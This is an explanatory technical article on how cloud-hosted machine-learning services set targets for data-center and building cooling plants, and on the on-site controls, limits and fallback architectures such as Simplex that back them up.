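# Cloud-hosted AI control of facilities and the local controls that back it up

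## How a cooling plant is controlled on site

In cloud-hosted AI control, a machine-learning program on computers outside a building sets targets for the equipment inside it. Sensors in the plant send temperature, flow and power readings to this program, or remote control service, over a network. The program uses them to compute new targets, such as how cold the cooling water should be, and sends these back. Devices on site then adjust the pumps, valves and compressors to move the plant towards the targets.

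The best-documented cases are cooling plants in data centers and large commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that space cooling uses around 10% of the world's electricity. In these plants, the remote service is added to an older automation system, which ran the plant before the service arrived and has to run it again when the service drops out. That older system mostly determines how much harm a bad or missing command can do.

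### From the room to the cooling tower

Heat in a data center comes from the servers, while in an office or a shopping center it comes from people, lights, sunlight and outdoor air. Fans blow the warm air over coils of pipe carrying cold water, which absorbs the heat. Pumps move the warmed water to the chiller, a large refrigeration machine that cools it, and then back to the coils. Engineers call this circuit the chilled-water loop.

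The chiller's compressor and refrigerant move the heat into a second circuit, the condenser-water loop, which runs to a cooling tower. Some of the water evaporates there and carries the heat into the air. When the weather is cold enough, the tower can remove all the heat with the compressors off, which engineers call free cooling. They measure the load on the plant in tons. One ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, so a megawatt of servers needs roughly 285 tons of cooling.

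Large plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly so that one can fail, so operators can choose how many to run. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper on simulated plants, ranks the number of running chillers as the most important control, because chillers draw the most power. Running fewer chillers doesn't always save energy. At one of the plants that Luo and colleagues studied, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons but less than one at 800 tons. Making the condenser water colder takes more fan power at the tower but lets the chillers run more efficiently.

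### A feedback loop

The equipment in the plant runs on feedback loops. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the parts of a loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction. Then the sensor measures again.

A controller can hold a temperature with only a thermometer and a rule, without a forecast or a model of the building. For example, a valve might have to keep the water entering a coil at 54°F (12°C) by blending chilled water at 44°F with water returning from the building at 64°F. Half of each gives 54°F. If the building heats up and the returning water reaches 68°F, the same blend comes out at 56°F, two degrees too warm. Suppose the controller checks every ten seconds and opens the valve to chilled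 water by two more percentage points for each degree of error. The first check moves the valve from 50% to 54%, and the blend falls to about 55.0°F. The next two corrections bring it to 54.5°F and then 54.3°F. The valve settles at a little over 58%, where the error is zero.

If the rule made a correction of ten percentage points per degree, the first correction would overshoot to 51.2°F, the second would raise the blend to 57.9°F, and the swings would keep growing. Technicians tune the size of the correction on site. Most industrial controllers use a fuller rule called PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which takes into account the present error, the error that has built up over time and how fast the error is changing.

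### Setpoints, sequences and interlocks

The 54°F in the example is a setpoint, the value that a local controller is meant to hold. Each chiller has a setpoint for the water leaving it and its own controller, which loads or unloads the compressor to reach that setpoint. Control loops are also nested, with the output of one serving as the setpoint of another. Supervisory control means choosing setpoints for local controllers instead of moving valves and motors.

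Without a remote service, a set of rules programmed on site, called a sequence of operations, makes most of the decisions about when each machine runs and at what setpoints. ASHRAE (2021), the American engineering society for heating and cooling, publishes a model sequence for chilled-water plants in Addendum x to its Guideline 36. For one type of plant, the chilled-water setpoint starts at its minimum. Every five minutes the logic can raise it by 0.75°F, up to a ceiling of 60°F, or lower it by 1°F for each request for colder water beyond the first two, up to 2.5°F per step. The requests are signals from the air-handling units, the boxes of fans and coils around the building. The setpoint therefore rises gradually, which saves compressor power, until the coils need colder water.

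Other rules cover starting and stopping chillers. When all the running chillers are screw or scroll machines, ASHRAE's rule starts the next one once the load reaches 80% of their capacity. In a plant with two 200-ton machines, the second starts at 160 tons. In one common layout, the control logic first cuts the running chillers to 75% of their current load, then starts a condenser-water pump, waits 30 seconds, slowly brings up the new chiller's own water pump, and finally starts the compressor. The pump comes up slowly because a sudden change of flow could trip the chillers already running.

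Plants differ a lot in how fast their rules change setpoints. *HVAC energy-saving strategies*, a trade-magazine article in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, describes a simpler rule that checks the chilled-water valves every 30 minutes and shifts the setpoint by half a degree, between 42°F and 48°F, according to how far open they are. Crossing that range takes at least six hours, while ASHRAE's five-minute rule could cover it in 40 minutes. For condenser water, ASHRAE's *Addendum r to Guideline 36-2021* (2024) calls for lowering the setpoint 1°F at a time, at intervals five minutes longer than those for chilled water, and raising it again if the towers cannot reach it.

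All of these rules reflect what someone judged best when they were written. Luo and colleagues point out that the number of possible setpoint combinations is enormous, that the best one depends on weather and load, and that the equipment changes as it ages. This leaves room for a machine-learning service to improve on the rules.

The building management system (BMS) runs the sequence on site, coordinates the local controllers, records data, raises alarms and gives operators their screens. NIST and others use "building automation system" for much the same thing. A remote service normally connects to the BMS. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the BMS could switch between its own rules and the recommendations of an outside program.

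An interlock stops or blocks equipment regardless of what any controller commands. A typical example is the flow switch in a chiller's water pipe. If the water stops flowing, the switch breaks a circuit and the compressor stops, and no setpoint can restart it until the water flows again. Refineries and chemical plants go further and install entire safety systems with their own sensors and logic. NIST describes these systems as often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in the controls does not disable the protection.

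Some protections that look like interlocks are only software. ASHRAE's sequence keeps the plant off when the outdoor temperature is below a lockout temperature, typically 60°F for buildings that can cool themselves with outside air. ASHRAE calls this a safety, but it works only while the program runs as written. Physical switches can also be bypassed. ASHRAE notes that many manufacturers allow installers to jumper out the condenser-water flow switch, or wire a bypass around it.

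### Levels of control

Industrial engineers sort these devices into levels, using a scheme from the 1990s called the Purdue model. The US cybersecurity agency and eight other government agencies still organize their examples around it in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Applied to a cooling plant, with rough time scales, it looks like this:

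| Level | In a cooling plant | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Temperature and flow sensors, valves, pump motors | Continuous |
| 1: local controllers | The chiller's own controller, valve and pump controllers | Milliseconds to seconds |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and the sequence of operations for the plant | Seconds to minutes |
| 3: site supervision | Long-term data records, scheduling and maintenance for the whole site | Hours to weeks |
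| 4 and 5: business networks | Energy reports, purchasing, company systems | Days to months |

The boundaries are not sharp in practice. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for control loops in general, and says a control center might poll its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds, for example. Some decisions in a cooling plant are made far less often. At the sites Luo and colleagues worked on, a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, and the order in which chillers took turns could change only every few weeks.

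A remote control service fits this scheme awkwardly because it does the work of level 2 or 3 from somewhere beyond level 5. AI can also run at different levels. CISA's examples include small pre-trained models inside level 1 controllers, for jobs such as spotting anomalies, and level 3 systems that give recommendations to operators.

### Advice, setpoints and direct control

Remote services differ in how far down the control levels they reach. On a mild evening, a plant holding its chilled water at 44°F could manage with 46°F.

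An advisory service displays a recommended setpoint, such as 46°F for the chilled water, which takes effect only if an operator enters it in the building management system (BMS). A service that controls setpoints enters the value itself, and the chiller's own controller unloads the compressor until the water reaches that temperature. Google's data-center cooling system works this way, as does the design in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where the learning program turns chillers on and off and adjusts their setpoints while PID controllers in the building use the water to hold room temperatures. Under direct control, the service sends the compressor loading and valve positions, and has to keep sending them because no on-site control loop makes corrections.

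A lost message has a different effect in each case. If advice fails to arrive, the operator carries on as before. If a setpoint fails to arrive, the chiller's loop still works and can keep holding the last one. If a direct command fails to arrive, the valve stays where it was while the load changes. In the blending example, a valve stuck at 50% lets the water drift from 54°F to 56°F, and one degree further for every two degrees the returning water warms.

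Some commands fall between setpoints and direct control of equipment. "Start chiller 2" belongs with the setpoints as long as logic on site handles the pumps, the delays and the order of steps. A pump speed is harder to classify. Operators may well call it a setpoint, and the pump's drive will hold it, but no local loop then checks whether that speed delivers enough water. A service that sends pump speeds is doing the job that a pressure loop in the plant would otherwise do.

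### Why some loops tolerate delay

If a message takes 0.2 seconds to go out over the internet and back, a service that updates setpoints every five minutes loses less than a tenth of one percent of each cycle to the network. Luo and colleagues allowed their program up to a minute of each five-minute cycle to choose an action from fresh readings, which is 300 times that delay. Even a 30-second loss of connection may do no harm, because the new setpoint can arrive late.

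If a control loop that corrects a motor ten times a second ran at the far end of the same link, each correction would use a reading two cycles old, and a 30-second dropout would skip 300 corrections.

Old readings can make a control loop unstable as well as slow. In the earlier valve example, the gentle rule moved the valve two percentage points per degree every ten seconds, and with fresh readings the error shrank by almost half at every step. If the temperature reading arrives 30 seconds late, the controller keeps opening the valve after the blend has passed 54°F, because it is still working from readings of 56°F. The water goes from 2 degrees too warm to about 2.4 too cold, then to 2.6 too warm, and the swings keep growing.

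The effect of a delay depends on how many control cycles it lasts. With this tuning, trouble starts at a delay of three cycles, which is 30 seconds for the valve, 0.3 seconds for a loop that acts ten times a second, and fifteen minutes for one that acts every five minutes. Internet delays occasionally exceed 0.3 seconds. A technician could steady the fast loop by making its rule even gentler, but the loop would then be too slow to correct the quick disturbances it is meant to handle.

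Sending setpoints over the internet follows the same design that engineers already use within single buildings. In a very large building, the pressure sensor that matters to the pumps may be far from them and reachable only over the building's network. In ASHRAE's sequence, a controller near that sensor calculates a pressure setpoint and sends only the setpoint to the plant controller, which runs the fast loop using a sensor wired directly to it. According to ASHRAE, running the loop over the network would make the pump speed unstable. This design also means that if the network fails, the pumps hold the last setpoint they received instead of going to full speed or stopping.

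### Cloud, on-site server and edge

Cloud services and on-site servers differ in where the computation runs and who administers the machine. A cloud service runs in a data center away from the facility. A hosting company administers the hardware, the vendor of the control service administers the software, and the facility's staff have access to neither. An on-site server is in the facility and keeps running when the internet link fails. The facility's staff, or a contractor they choose, administer it.

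Edge computing runs the program close to the equipment, often on a small computer beside the local controllers. NIST uses the term more broadly, for computing anywhere between the data source and the cloud. Even when the computer is on site, a vendor may administer it remotely, installing updates and new models and holding the passwords. Such a computer can keep running when the connection is lost and still leave the facility as dependent on the vendor as a cloud service would.

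## What the remote service sends and what stays on site

Google's AI system for cooling its data centers began as an advisory service. In 2016, Google and its AI research company, DeepMind, built a program that recommended settings for the cooling plants, and operators reviewed each recommendation and entered it themselves. Operators reported learning from it, for instance to spread the cooling load over more machines, but said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which runs in the cloud and sends its settings straight to the plant's control system.

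### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes the system goes through these steps:

1. The cloud software collects a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant.
2. Neural networks, which have learned from the plant's past data, predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings. The possible combinations number in the billions.
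3. The software estimates its confidence in each combination and discards those with low confidence.
4. From the rest, it chooses the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that also satisfy a list of safety limits. The data center's operators define this list.
5. It sends the chosen settings to the data center.
6. The local control system checks them against its own, separate limits.
7. The plant's equipment carries them out.

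In each cycle, the data center sends thousands of readings to the cloud and receives a much shorter list of settings. The neural networks stay in the cloud, while the local controllers, the second list of limits and the older control rules stay on site.

The confidence step matters because a neural network produces a prediction for any input, including conditions absent from its training data. If a plant has always run its chilled water between 42°F and 48°F, a network trained on its records will still predict energy use at 58°F, and that prediction may be far too low. A program that searches billions of combinations for the lowest predicted energy use is likely to select such errors unless the confidence step removes them first.

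Gamble and Gao do not explain what happens to a setting that fails the local check. The local system might reject it, change it to the nearest permitted value, or leave AI control.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but give the location of only some of them. The inferences in this table rest mainly on the principle that a protection against losing the cloud service cannot depend on that service.

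| Mechanism | Where it runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which removes low-confidence actions | Cloud | Gamble and Gao's description |
| Two-layer verification of each action | One layer in the cloud, one on site | Gamble and Gao's description |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | On site | Gamble and Gao's description |
| Constant communication between the cloud software and the plant | Both ends | Follows from the description |
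| Human override, which takes precedence over any AI action | On site | Inference: the data center's operators use it |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state if the AI violates safety limits | On site | Inference: it has to work with the link down |
| Smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes | On site | Inference: it acts on the equipment during the failover |
| Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety limits | Probably both | Inference: the failover needs a local trigger |

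The "neutral state" is the vaguest item. It could mean that the plant holds its last settings, moves to a fixed set of safe ones, or returns to its on-site rules. Gamble and Gao list the rules separately, so the neutral state may be a brief step before the plant switches to them. They also don't say what the constant communication is for, but it most likely lets each end detect when the other has stopped sending.

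### What Google saved

When Google switched on direct control, the cooling plants were about 12% more efficient than their historical baseline, and nine months later they were around 30% more efficient. Gamble and Gao measured efficiency in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, so a plant that had used 0.60 kW per ton would have gone to about 0.53 and then to 0.42. These percentages apply only to cooling, which is one part of a data center's electricity use.

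Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, as the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million over the same period. But other conditions also change over nine months, especially the weather, and one of Google's operators said the system learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal. Gamble and Gao do not explain how Google corrected the comparison for weather or load, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

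Google got these savings while confining the system to a narrower operating range than the plants could have used. The developers accepted smaller savings in return for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A narrow range limits the damage from a bad choice. If the software can pick only temperatures from 44°F to 48°F, its worst mistake is four degrees, whatever goes wrong in the neural network.

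### The Trane trials

In its own facilities, Google owned the software, the plants and the servers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* covers a harder case, in which Google and DeepMind worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, on two outside facilities. One was a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus. The other was a commercial building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

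Every five minutes the software chose 12 values. At one of the sites, five of these were temperatures: one for each of three chillers, one for the cooling tower and one for the water in free-cooling mode. Two more were the flow of condenser water and the pressure difference that drives chilled water around the buildings. The other five were the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps to run.

Trying only four values for each temperature, flow and pressure gives 16,384 combinations, and the 432 possible sets of counts bring the total to about seven million. The sites had 59 limits on the settings themselves, which ruled out most of these combinations. In each cycle, the software scored about 100,000 candidates, sampled more densely near the current settings.

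The software scored each candidate with ten neural networks that predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures. The networks had the same design, but each started training from different random values and received the data in a different order. Their predictions agreed except where they had seen little relevant data, and the software used the standard deviation of the ten predictions as its measure of uncertainty.

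A candidate passed only if its average prediction plus one standard deviation stayed within each limit. Suppose the chilled water must not go above 45°F. A candidate with an average prediction of 44.5°F and a standard deviation of 0.2°F comes to 44.7°F and passes. One with an average of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 1.0°F comes to 45.2°F and fails, even though its average is lower.

The software then ranked the remaining candidates by energy, again adding the uncertainty. A candidate at 300 kW with a standard deviation of 5 counted as 305 and beat one at 295 kW with a standard deviation of 20, which counted as 315. In 5% of cycles the software subtracted the uncertainty instead, which put the second candidate ahead, at 275 against 295. It then picked at random, with a strong preference for the best scores. These choices produced data about settings where the networks' predictions were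 uncertain. In a full day of control, the software would therefore have sent about 14 deliberate experiments to a working plant, all within the predicted limits.

Luo and colleagues wrote new rules, rather than using the networks, to choose how many chillers to run. This choice matters most for the plant's energy use. Because of the two-hour limit on switching chillers, it required looking two hours ahead, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

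#### A new model every day

The team retrained the networks each day on all the data up to that point. A month of operation gave only about 10,000 examples. Trane's older rules had left a much larger record, but they had reused the same few settings, so networks trained on that record predicted energy use from the weather and the load and ignored the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing settings.

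To catch this, the team wrote tests based on known behavior. In one test, they took a moment when two chillers were running, changed the number to one in the network's input, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change in the plant's records. They then decided whether to deploy a new model based mainly on its combined score across a few dozen such relationships. They also ended up training only on data from periods of AI control, although they had about ten times as much data from periods under the older rules.

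The program in charge of a plant could therefore differ slightly from day to day. During the trials, engineers also made several improvements to the on-site program that turned its recommendations into equipment commands.

#### The switch in the building

Trane's sequence of operations ran each plant by default. The software began sending recommendations when it was ready, but they took effect only after a BMS operator flipped a switch to accept them. From then on, the BMS ran its own safety checks on each recommendation and could modify it before passing it to the equipment.

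Control returned automatically to the older rules if the software broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no recommendation. Sometimes it produced none because the limits contradicted one another and left no valid option, and the team then had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary. Either side could also switch the software off by hand, after which only Trane could let it resume control.

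Luo and colleagues don't say where their software ran. It was probably offsite, because they describe it as sending recommendations to the facility and mention cloud-connected building management systems as a way to do this kind of control.

#### Savings of 9% and 13%

The trials had a better comparison than the one from Google's own data centers. The software and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months at each site. The team discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The software used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the limits about as well as the rules did, though neither always did so, partly because some limits were too tight.

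Trane had tuned its rules before the trials to prepare the sites for AI, so the savings were smaller than they would be against a typical neglected plant. However, the trials ran in mild seasons, and the software saved most when the weather was cool and the load was light. When the machines run close to full capacity, there are few operating choices left to improve. Average savings could be lower over a full year with a hot summer.

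### Where later systems do their computing

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, installed their control program on a server inside a large commercial data center in China. They had trained it on 15 to 20 months of exported records. Every five minutes, the program set the fan speed and water-valve opening of each air-cooling unit in two server rooms. These units blow cold air towards the servers.

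This is direct control, and it replaces the feedback loop in each unit. For a room with 11 units, the program sends 22 numbers per cycle. Each is the average of its latest five outputs, so a sudden change in output takes 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full. Direct commands have to keep arriving, which is a good reason to keep the server nearby. The data center's operator introduced the program gradually, at first letting it control only four units per room while the others stayed on their own controllers.

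The team saw no breach of the temperature limits in more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024. Relative to the servers' energy use, the air-cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy than they had under their own controllers. In one room that meant about 30 kW instead of 37 kW, for about 600 kW of servers. These figures exclude the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The program tended to slow the fans and open the water valves a little, which could shift some of the energy use to the chillers and pumps. The speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the water did not change noticeably, but the team did not report the chillers' power use.

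Phaidra, a company with staff from DeepMind, Google and Trane, works on cooling that must respond much faster. In the newest AI data centers, liquid coolant flows past the chips, and a coolant distribution unit pumps it and controls its temperature. When a large AI job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. According to Phaidra (2026), an ordinary feedback loop takes three to five minutes to respond because it reacts only after the coolant warms up. Phaidra's software monitors the electrical power going into the server racks and changes the unit's setpoints before the heat arrives. The company says the software responds in under ten seconds and that temperature spikes were 75% to 80% smaller than with well-tuned conventional loops.

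These are all claims by Phaidra and its partners, and the details vary between sources. Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) reports temperature spikes of 3°C to 5°C falling to less than 0.5°C across a 100-megawatt cluster, while the product page for its Liquid Cooling Agent gives spikes of 5°C to 6°C falling to about 1°C. The software trained in simulation first and kept learning after installation, so here too the model changes while it controls the plant.

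Phaidra's announcements and product page do not show where the software runs. Phaidra's *Next Level IT Security* (2024) mentions cloud services and the company's own cloud infrastructure. It adds that the service leaves the customer's local control system in place, and that this system ignores commands outside local bounds. The post is older than the liquid-cooling announcements and may describe a different arrangement. Speed doesn't show where the software runs either, because a round trip to the cloud fits easily into ten seconds. But a 30-second dropout, which a five-minute cycle can absorb, would last through an entire jump in load.

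OVHcloud, a French cloud company, has removed the network from the control loop that balances water flow. Its *Industrial Excellence meets Artificial Intelligence* describes a system in which each rack has a valve, a flow meter and two temperature sensors, and draws only the water it needs. The coolant distribution unit has no cable or radio link to the racks. It senses the changes in pressure and flow in the shared pipe when the valves open or close, and adjusts its pumps. Its control panel also runs the fans and water sprays of the outdoor coolers.

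Rack readings travel electronically to the control panel and then to a central store for analysis. If that link failed, the water would still go where the racks needed it. OVHcloud describes decisions by AI as a next step. Its claim of up to 50% less power in the cooling loop can't be compared with savings from software alone, because it covers a redesign of pipes, pumps and fans as well as controls.

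| System | What the software sets | Where it runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Settings for the cooling plant | Cloud | 12% rising to about 30% less energy per ton of cooling |
| Trane trials, 2022 | Temperatures, flow, pressure and equipment counts | Probably offsite, though Luo and colleagues don't say | 9% and 13% less energy for the chiller plant |
| Tsinghua, 2025 | Fan speeds and valve openings | On site | 14% to 21% less energy for the air-cooling units, relative to server energy |
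| Phaidra's liquid-cooling software, 2026 | Setpoints of the coolant distribution unit | Undisclosed | Temperature spikes 75% to 80% smaller (company claim) |
| OVHcloud | Pump speed, fans, water sprays | On site | Up to 50% less power in the cooling loop (company claim, whole redesign) |

### How a command gets into the plant

A service outside the building has to get its commands through the firewall, which allows or blocks network traffic according to a list of rules. In one design, the service connects to a device in the plant whenever it has a command to send. The command arrives at once, but the firewall needs a permanent rule that allows connections from outside, and anyone who finds the address can try to connect too.

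In the other design, a small on-site computer, the gateway, opens a connection to the service, sends the latest readings and asks for new settings, which the service sends in its reply. Firewalls normally let replies through when the connection began inside, so the facility doesn't have to accept incoming connections from the internet. Software Defined Automation's *Connectivity solution architecture* describes such a gateway, which connects out through port 443, the port used for ordinary encrypted web traffic, with no inbound port open.

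Hubgrade, a service for wastewater plants and sewer networks, uses the same approach. According to documentation from Kruger, a Danish water-treatment company, the plant's controllers connect to a cloud server to send measurements and request updated setpoints. Each setpoint has one unique label, or tag, in the cloud and another in the plant, and an engineer has to link the two before any values can pass between them.

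Collecting commands this way adds some delay. In a design by Automata Controls, a small vendor, a controller built on a Raspberry Pi posts sensor readings every 45 seconds and fetches commands every five minutes, so a new command can wait almost five minutes before the controller fetches it. That would be acceptable for a chilled-water setpoint but far too slow for the load jumps that Phaidra describes. A gateway can avoid the wait by keeping its connection open, so that commands arrive as soon as the service sends them.

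Gamble and Gao say that Google's cloud software "pulls" its snapshot from the plant, which may mean that the requests come from outside, but they don't say which end opens the connection.

An outbound connection lets a site block incoming connections from strangers, but it does not restrict what the service at the other end can send. Software Defined Automation's customers, for example, use theirs to edit the programs in their plant's controllers from a web browser, which gives them far more control than changing a setpoint. Restrictions have to come from elsewhere, such as a short list of linked tags or limits in the BMS.

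A facility that only needs monitoring can block all data from coming back in. Emerson's *DeltaV Edge Environment* sends a plant's data out in a single stream and offers an optional data diode, which lets data through in only one direction and so makes remote control impossible. Software can also be read-only. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that the data center company Aligned is installing Phaidra's Prism, which reads the building's systems and advises operators but does not control equipment. Unlike a diode, which has to be physically replaced, a software restriction can be removed by an update.

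Some commands come from other software in the same building. NVIDIA (2026) describes a system for liquid-cooled AI clusters in which the cluster management software exchanges messages with the BMS. If a sensor detects a leak, the cluster software can stop jobs and isolate the affected machines, while the BMS handles the power circuits and cooling valves.

The gateway can pass an incoming command to the BMS or write it directly to the equipment. The Trane trials used the BMS, which could check and change each recommendation. The Tsinghua server wrote directly to the air-cooling units over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Direct commands bypass the limits in the BMS, so any check on them has to be in the gateway or in the equipment itself.

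## The local check on each command

A local check receives each command from the remote service before the equipment does, and passes it on, changes it or blocks it. Some checks need only the command, and others need live readings from the plant or a forecast of how it will respond.

### Range limits and rate limits

A range limit accepts any value between two fixed bounds:

minimum ≤ command ≤ maximum

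If a command falls outside the range, the controller can reject it or clamp it, meaning replace it with the nearest permitted value. With bounds of 42°F and 48°F, clamping changes a chilled-water setpoint of 58°F to 48°F.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* lists the allowed ranges for one of the two Trane sites. The software could set each chiller from 40°F to 52°F, the cooling tower from 40°F to 100°F, and the condenser-water flow from 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute. Because such ranges have to cover every season and load, they allow a value suited to a cold night even on the hottest afternoon. Homes need simpler limits. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a heating trial in occupied homes in which the developers blocked any thermostat setpoint below 17°C from either of the two competing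 programs.

A rate limit restricts how far a value can move in one step:

−maximum step ≤ new command − last command ≤ maximum step

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system that proposes an opening for each chilled-water valve every five minutes. Each valve can move at most ten percentage points per cycle. If a valve is 30% open and the software requests 90%, the valve goes to 40% and needs at least five more cycles to reach 90%. The limit is measured from the last command the valve carried out, whoever issued it, so the software cannot cause a jump when it takes over from an operator. A separate guard holds a valve in position for three cycles and ignores changes smaller than two points.

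Rate limits slow helpful changes along with harmful ones. ASHRAE's sequence reduces this problem by lowering the chilled-water setpoint in bigger steps than it raises it, so the plant can increase cooling faster than it reduces it.

### Two acceptable commands that make a bad pair

The heat that water carries out of a building depends on two quantities at once:

heat removed (kW) = flow (kg/s) × 4.186 × temperature rise (K)

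The 4.186 is the energy, in kilojoules, that warms a kilogram of water by one kelvin (K), which is the same size as one degree Celsius. The remote service can set the flow from 20 to 40 kg/s and the chilled-water setpoint from 8°C to 10°C. If the water returns from the building at 14°C, the temperature rise is between 4 K and 6 K.

| Flow | Setpoint 8°C (rise of 6 K) | Setpoint 10°C (rise of 4 K) |
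|---|---|---|
| 40 kg/s | 1,005 kW | 670 kW |
| 20 kg/s | 502 kW | 335 kW |

On a quiet night with a load of 300 kW, the bottom right corner is a good choice because it saves pump and compressor power. The ranges therefore have to include both 20 kg/s and 10°C. If the service sends the same pair when the load is 800 kW, both values pass their range checks, but the water fails to remove 465 kW of the heat. The building and the returning water then warm up. At 20 kg/s, the water cannot carry 800 kW until it returns at about 19.6°C, and by then the rooms are far too hot.

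Narrower ranges don't solve this. At a load of 400 kW, the plant can safely cut its flow to 20 kg/s or raise its setpoint to 10°C, but it can't do both. Any pair of separate ranges that permits each change also permits the two together. The plant needs a rule that covers several variables:

flow × 4.186 × (return temperature − setpoint) ≥ load

More generally, an engineer writes some formula g for the commands u and the current readings x, and the check requires g(u, x) ≤ 0. These formulas can become complicated. Luo and colleagues print one of theirs:

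t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other letters are a mixture of readings and values that the facility manager chose. The other letters aren't identified individually, but the formula looks like a ceiling that changes with another reading, perhaps the outdoor temperature. For example, the ceiling on a water temperature might be 3°F above a target that falls from 48°F to 42°F as the outdoor temperature rises from 60°F to 90°F, with an absolute maximum of 50°F. The ceiling would then be 50°F at 60°F outdoors, 48°F at 75°F and 45°F at 90°F.

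### Predicting the plant's response

A predictive check estimates the reading that would follow from a command:

predicted reading + margin for uncertainty ≤ limit

Google's software ran this check on its candidate commands in the Trane trials. It can stop a command that looks reasonable now but would make the water too warm in ten minutes. The check is only as reliable as the prediction, and the Trane paper does not present it as a guarantee.

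Luo and colleagues divided their limits into two groups. The 59 limits on commands had to hold every time, and the software could ensure this by generating only candidate commands that satisfied them. The other 24 applied to later sensor readings, such as a water temperature that must not go above 45°F. They found these "impossible to guarantee". The temperature depends on the weather and on earlier commands still taking effect, as well as on the command the software is about to send. Some of these limits also required planning several steps ahead.

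The team also considered a penalty for each violation, so that the software could weigh a small breach against the energy saved, but found it very hard to settle on the penalties. Instead, they designed the software to respect the limits if its predictions were right, and made manual adjustments where it fell short. This was acceptable because the two facilities could tolerate small violations.

### Simplex and the point of no return

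A plant can be within its limits and already be certain to break them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. They distinguish the allowed states, which satisfy the limits now, from the safe states, from which a controller can keep satisfying them.

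In the cooling example, suppose that all 465 kW of leftover heat goes into 20,000 kg of water in the pipes. The water warms by one degree every three minutes. If the limit is 18°C and a backup controller needs six minutes to bring up full cooling, the water will gain two more degrees after the backup starts. The backup has to take over by 16°C:

current temperature + warming rate × recovery time ≤ limit

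Water between 16°C and 18°C is still within an ordinary limit, but a violation has become unavoidable. If a temperature reading arrives only every five minutes, the water can warm by 1.7 degrees between readings, so the backup has to take over at about 14.3°C.

*Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) reports this problem in a simulated plant with three one-megawatt chillers. The chillers could increase their output only at a limited rate. When demand rose steeply, conventional rules could start them too late, and the return water temperature could go outside its safety bounds.

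The Simplex architecture puts the recoverable states at the center of the design. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set it out in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. It has three parts:

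- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify;
- a simple controller that engineers have verified;
- decision logic, also verified, that chooses which of them controls the plant.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program may rearrange a list but not add, delete or alter items. A short check confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. In control, there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct, so Simplex checks where the command would leave the system. If the simple controller might no longer be able to keep the system stable from there, the decision logic rejects the command. It accepts any other command, even one of doubtful quality.

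Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The design works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the decision logic. The simple controller must also run on time and work correctly under all the faults the designers assumed. In a cooling plant, the BMS's sequence of operations is the natural candidate for the simple controller. A remote service could corrupt that sequence if it had permission to edit controller programs, but not if it could only write setpoints.

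Two later changes to Simplex matter for buildings. In the traditional version, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, which would end a building's energy savings the first time that happened. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to switch back. The traditional version also requires proof in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. This is useful for cooling plants because Trane's own rules sometimes broke the limits in the trials, so nobody could have proved them safe in advance.

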